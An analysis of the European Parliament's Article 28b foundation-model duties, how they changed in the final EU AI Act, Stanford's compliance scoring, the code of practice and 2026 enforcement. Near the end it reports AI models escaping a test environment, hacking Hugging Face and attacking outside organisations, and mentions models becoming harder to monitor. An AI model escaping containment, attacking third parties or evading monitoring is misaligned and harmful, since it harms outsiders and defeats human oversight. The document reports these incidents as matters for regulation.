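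In AI safety research, corrigibility means that a system does not resist when its developers correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Neither Article 28b nor the recitals on foundation models define the word, so a regulator could have taken it to mean only that developers can fix errors. In the researchers' sense, corrigibility is the part of the article closest to the concern in the letter about controlling very powerful AI. But it is a single word in a list, and MEPs did not specify how to test for it.

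**Energy.** Providers had to use technical standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, but only once those standards existed. They also had to build models so that people could measure the energy and resources the models consumed. The text leaves unclear whether this second duty also had to wait for the standards, because the sentence about the delay comes between the two requirements.

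Article 28b required providers of foundation models to write "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions" so that downstream providers, the companies building products on the model, could meet their own obligations. A hospital supplier and a recruitment firm need different information about a model, and its maker may not know that either will use it. The article did not specify how far providers had to anticipate these needs.

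**Quality management.** Providers needed an internal system to ensure and document compliance, "with the possibility to experiment" in how they did so. This freedom was useful to companies while nobody knew what good practice looked like, but it made it harder to prove that a system was inadequate.

**Registration** was the most concrete duty, because an annex listed what a provider had to enter in the EU database. The list included the model's data sources, its capabilities and limitations, the computing power and time used to train it, its results on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and the outcome of internal and external testing. The provider also had to explain why each remaining risk could not be reduced. The annex still cites this duty as point (e) of Article 28b, which was correct in April, but it had become point (g) by June.

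Providers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the model went on the market.

Much of the vagueness in Article 28b was deliberate. The article required providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including technical standards and benchmarking guidance that European bodies had yet to write. This would have let the requirements keep up with the technology, but a company reading them in June 2023 could not tell, for instance, what level of interpretability would satisfy a regulator.

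### Three more duties for generative AI

Article 28b placed three further duties on providers of foundation models used in generative AI, meaning systems specifically intended to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video. The same duties applied to companies that adapted someone else's model for that purpose.

The first requirement was to follow Article 52(1), under which people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. In a recital, MEPs described the aim more broadly as disclosing that AI, not a human, had produced the content. A chatbot that displays a notice saying it is a machine satisfies the narrower rule, but someone who later reads its text in an article wouldn't see that notice.

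Providers also had to train and design their models with "adequate safeguards" against producing content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. These aims can conflict, since a strict filter for terrorist propaganda may also block a historian's questions about it. The article did not specify how often a model could acceptably block lawful content or produce unlawful content.

Finally, providers had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Copyright protects most writing automatically, and no central register lists all protected works, so a complete list for a model trained on the web would be enormous and probably impossible to compile. A summary was more realistic, but MEPs did not specify how detailed it had to be. A sentence such as "we used books and news sites" would not tell a novelist whether a company had copied her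 work.

### What changed between April and June

Several of the stricter requirements in the April draft had disappeared by the time Parliament voted:

| Subject | Draft of 14 April | Article 28b as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Collect identity details and a promise of lawful use; check random samples | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Notify national authorities | No such duty |
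| Independent experts | Required in risk work and model evaluation | An example of an "appropriate" method |
| Energy and resources | No such duty | Reduce consumption; make it measurable |
| Unlawful output | Safeguards against "illegal content" | Safeguards against content "in breach of Union law" |
| Copyrighted training data | "Document and disclose" its use | Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use |

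The small change in the wording on independent experts could have mattered a great deal. Under the April draft, a laboratory could not have evaluated its model entirely by itself, but under the June text it could have argued that testing by its own staff was also appropriate. The June text weakened the copyright duty by accepting a summary, but strengthened it by requiring providers to make that summary public. The April draft had not specified who should receive the disclosure.

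By June, MEPs had also moved a rule on long-term support into a recital, which can guide a court but does not create a duty. The April draft had obliged a company that offered its model as an online service to keep helping downstream providers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them enough information to manage alone. A binding duty to share information remained where a customer built the model directly into a high-risk system.

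One provision about very powerful AI survived from the April draft. It required the AI Office, a new EU body, to track "large training runs", meaning the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold". The text in the Official Journal, the EU's official record, keeps this task almost word for word in Article 56b. The office was to set the threshold, "record and monitor known instances" and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models.

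The word "known" was a serious limitation. Developers had no duty to announce a large training run, and the Act largely exempted research and development before a product reached the market. They had to register their computing power and training time only just before releasing a model. Before then, the office would have depended on what companies chose to tell it.

### Stanford's test of ten providers

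The day after Parliament's vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2023) checked how far existing models met the new requirements. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, they found 22 requirements for providers in Parliament's text and assessed the 12 that they could judge from public information. Of these, three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

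The researchers gave ten providers between 0 and 4 points on each of 12 requirements, for a maximum of 48. Parliament had not specified exactly what compliance meant, so they had to write their own scoring guide. Two of them scored every provider separately, and then the whole team settled the differences. Before that discussion, the two scorers' agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two people agree completely. That is good agreement, but the two experts still sometimes read the evidence differently despite using the same detailed guide.

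No provider came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from the research collaboration BigScience, scored highest, with 36 points. Among the better-known models, Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Techzine's *Research* reported that Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored fewer than ten points.

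Providers did worst on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The annex required them to explain why they could not reduce their remaining risks, and none did. Open and closed models also fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources. Google scored 11 out of 12 on deployment, which is easier to monitor when customers can use a model only through the company's own service.

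These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would look the same as one that had never tested it, so the low score for Claude doesn't show that Anthropic took less care than Meta. This matters less for some requirements, which were themselves duties to disclose. But the researchers had to leave out several of the most substantive requirements because there was too little public evidence, and they warned that full compliance would be harder than their scores suggested.

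Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless considered the rules feasible. The better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement add up to 42. Between them, the two developers had already done most of what the rules required, but this does not show that one company could easily do all of it. OpenAI had withheld details of GPT-4's data and hardware, citing competition and safety, and an open-source developer cannot easily track a model after release.

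The researchers later added a note that the results describe only June 2023, since both the Act and company practice had changed considerably. They also took a position on the law. They had recommended making transparency the first priority, and their centre "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the following months, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

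### The same duties for every model

Article 28b applied to any model that met the definition, however capable it was, so the same basic duties applied to a university's small language model and to GPT-4. The Brussels think tank Bruegel argued for placing the full set of obligations only on "systemic" models, because their makers tend to be larger and can better afford to comply, and because a small firm with few customers can do less damage. It suggested that data sources or computing resources might help identify systemic models. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted policymakers to consider limiting some additional duties, such as reporting how people use a model, to the most influential providers.

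The argument about cost is stronger than the one about damage. A small company could release a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and a single customer could do a lot of harm with it, so customer numbers are a poor guide to that kind of danger.

In the recitals, Parliament described the duties as "proportionate" and said that narrower models fell outside the definition because they were easier to interpret and less unpredictable. This distinguishes models by breadth but not by power. MEPs could have used their existing concept of "large training runs" to separate powerful models from weak ones, but they used it only in the AI Office's monitoring duties. The final Act introduced two levels of duty.

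Open-source developers had a related worry, which critics had already raised about the Council's text. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) pointed out that the researchers' brief had not considered open source separately. Article 28b expressly covered models released under free and open-source licences. Volunteers who gave a model away would have had to set up a quality management system and keep records for ten years, even if their project ended long before then.

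MEPs were generally sympathetic to open source. In the recitals they credited it with adding €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's economy, and wrote that sharing free AI components on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. The Act exempted most such components, but the same provision ended, "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models".

These passages can be reconciled if uploading a free model doesn't place it on the market. Article 28b would then bind a company that sells support for its open model, but not volunteers who only publish one. However, the recital refers only to "components", not foundation models, so volunteers could not have relied on that reading with much confidence.

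## The vote of 11 May 2023 and what became of the rules

The IMCO and LIBE committees voted on the AI Act on 11 May 2023, two weeks after the political groups had agreed on its text, including Article 28b. The European Parliament's press release reported 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), which names every voter, lists only 83 in favour, and the difference has no obvious explanation.

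| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European People's Party | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside the groups | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the twelve MEPs who had signed the April letter voted in favour. The other two, Voss and Lagodinsky, are not on the list.

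This was a vote on the whole bill, so it is poor evidence of what members thought of Article 28b. The dispute that day was over facial recognition. The EPP opposed a ban on identifying people in public places in real time, but the committees kept the ban in a separate vote by 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. Nearly all the EPP's members then voted for the bill despite the ban. Some members may likewise have accepted foundation model rules they disliked.

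The co-rapporteurs did not mention foundation models in their official comments. Benifei spoke of "landmark legislation that must resist the challenge of time", and Tudorache called the Act very likely the most important law of Parliament's term. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, said in its *Reaction to the AI Act vote in committee* (2023) that "at first glance" the text struck a good balance, but she wanted companies to be able to try out the rules before they became binding.

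The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. About four in five of those taking part voted in favour, almost the same share as in committee. According to Parliament's minutes, Tudorache then asked the chamber to send the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, and members agreed.

### The trilogue

In October 2023, the negotiators moved from Article 28b's single set of duties towards light duties for all models and extra ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy then objected to any binding rules for models, and a technical meeting on 10 November broke down. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young company building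 such models, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and worried about burdening them while they tried to catch up with American rivals.

Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed a compromise to the other governments on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes the compromise as containing "only very limited obligations". Extra duties would apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could therefore do serious harm across the EU. A model would presumably qualify if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Companies could follow a code of practice approved by the Commission to show that they complied.

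The text changed considerably in the next eight days. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a draft of 6 December, differed from Spain's in several ways:

- The computing threshold fell to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the number of business users no longer triggered the extra duties automatically.
- Only models with systemic risk had to undergo evaluation. Spain's draft had required it of every model.
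- Providers had to deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.
- The definition of systemic risk now included harm to fundamental rights.
- The Commission would change the threshold through delegated acts, which Parliament can block, instead of implementing acts, which it cannot.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the final Act includes the threshold of 10^25 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each continuously doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach the threshold.

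Parliament got binding duties backed by fines, and the three governments got lighter rules for most models, plus codes that companies would help write. The codes left much of the detail for later. Tudorache had criticised the Council for putting off the details, but his own negotiations also did this to a lesser extent.

### Article 28b and the final Act compared

Articles 51 and 52 of the final Act set out which models have systemic risk. Article 53 contains the duties for all general-purpose models, Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk.

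| Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act: every model | Final Act: extra duties for systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify and reduce risks | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Describe the data and any such checks in the documentation | None |
| Reach appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | No duty | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; protect it against cyberattack |
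| Reduce energy use and make it measurable | Document known or estimated energy use | None |
| Give downstream providers documentation and instructions | Kept | None |
| Run a quality management system | Dropped | None |
| Register the model in an EU database | Dropped | Notify the Commission, which publishes a list |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Kept only for the EU representatives of foreign providers | None |
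| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Moved to the rules on AI systems | None |
| Build in safeguards against unlawful content | Dropped | No separate duty |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Widened to all training content; a policy on respecting copyright added | None |
| No duty to report serious incidents | No duty | Report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities |

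The final Act dropped most of the duties to act for providers of models below the systemic-risk level. Stanford CRFM counted 25 requirements in the Act and found that only the copyright requirement obliged these providers to do something other than supply information. If a company's mid-sized model writes convincing fraudulent emails, the company must describe the model to regulators on request, but these articles do not require it to do anything about the emails.

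The public also learns less than it would have under Parliament's version. The training data summary is the only document that every provider must publish. Test results, which Parliament wanted in the EU database, now go to regulators, and the Act gives independent researchers no right to access models to check those results.

The final Act is stricter than Article 28b on a few points. MEPs had dropped incident reporting between April and June 2023, but the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The maximum fine rose by half, to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of their model meeting the systemic-risk criterion or of learning that it will. This fixes a weakness in Parliament's text, under which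 the AI Office would have monitored only the large training runs it knew about.

Voss got part of what he had wanted on copyright. EU law already let rights holders forbid data mining of their work, except for scientific research. Providers now need a policy for respecting those refusals, wherever they train their models, but they still don't need prior permission from authors who have not opted out.

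The word "corrigibility" disappeared, and a recital on systemic risk instead mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. This wording is much closer to the concern in the April letter than anything in Article 28b. A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one helps explain what a provider must look for under Article 55.

Open-source developers got an exemption that many of them had wanted. If they publish a model's parameters and architecture under a free licence, they don't have to write the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

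Stanford's researchers had proposed sorting models mainly by their demonstrated effect on the market. Computing power, which the Act's threshold uses, is probably a better guide to what a model can do, and regulators can measure it before release. But a company can train a small model to be very good at one dangerous task, and better methods will let others reach the same ability with less computing. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and letting a provider above it argue that its model is harmless. In August 2024, when the Act entered into force, Stanford CRFM cited estimates that eight models from seven developers had passed the threshold.

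### The dispute over the code of practice

The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, which had nearly a thousand participants and four working groups led by independent experts. In March 2025, Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen at the Commission. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, they said that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" in the draft, and called this a "dangerous, undemocratic" way of narrowing a text that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Their examples of the risks included a provider taking extreme political positions or helping foreign interference in an election. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

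The MEPs had a good case. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, which the negotiators added in the last days of the talks. The drafters could have replied that the definition is also limited to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, so on a strict reading discrimination might not count. But if that reading excluded most harm to fundamental rights, the negotiators would have had little reason to add fundamental rights to the definition.

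The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to assess four dangers in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they largely decide for themselves whether their model poses a systemic risk of that kind. The MEPs therefore got part of what they had asked for. Benifei and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, but worried about how it would work in practice. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

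By 2026 the Commission described the law in terms closer to the MEPs' reading. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission listed "threats to fundamental rights" among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, along with cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of human control.

### Enforcement begins

The duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for a model that can generate language to count as general-purpose, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission could not penalise breaches of the rules for the first year.

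That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) sets out. It can also have a model taken off the market. An amendment to the Act had postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so the rules Parliament added in spring 2023 came into use before much of the scheme the Commission had designed in 2021.

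The rules had already faced their first test in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His complaint was partly premature, because the office could not yet compel anyone to answer when the break-in happened. But it was fair to ask whether the new duty to report incidents was working. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the problem may have been timing.

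Staffing was another worry. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate the models, and by autumn the AI Office's safety unit still had only about 40. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but also gives the office more work, including supervising many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

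The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how laboratories stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

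Many of those companies had published only a vague summary of their training data, or none. The Commission had issued a template, but it was still pressing companies for the summary, the most basic disclosure the law requires. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine it for not answering.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

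It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before release, and lawyers argue that this exempts testing. The Commission's best counterargument is probably Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Negotiators added the word "development" in the first week of December 2023, and it would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, and the exclusion would be a weak defence if OpenAI had already released it.

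Virkkunen said in October that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. Several MEPs who had signed the 2023 letter disagreed. Uuk told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Benifei, Voss and van Sparrentak had all said the incidents exposed gaps in the law. Benifei wanted new rules on who pays when AI causes harm, since the Commission had withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability law. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two other MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to make full use of the existing powers. The signatories also asked for staff who could verify what companies declare about their own models. In 2023, Parliament had already pointed to a shortage of such experts.

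Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
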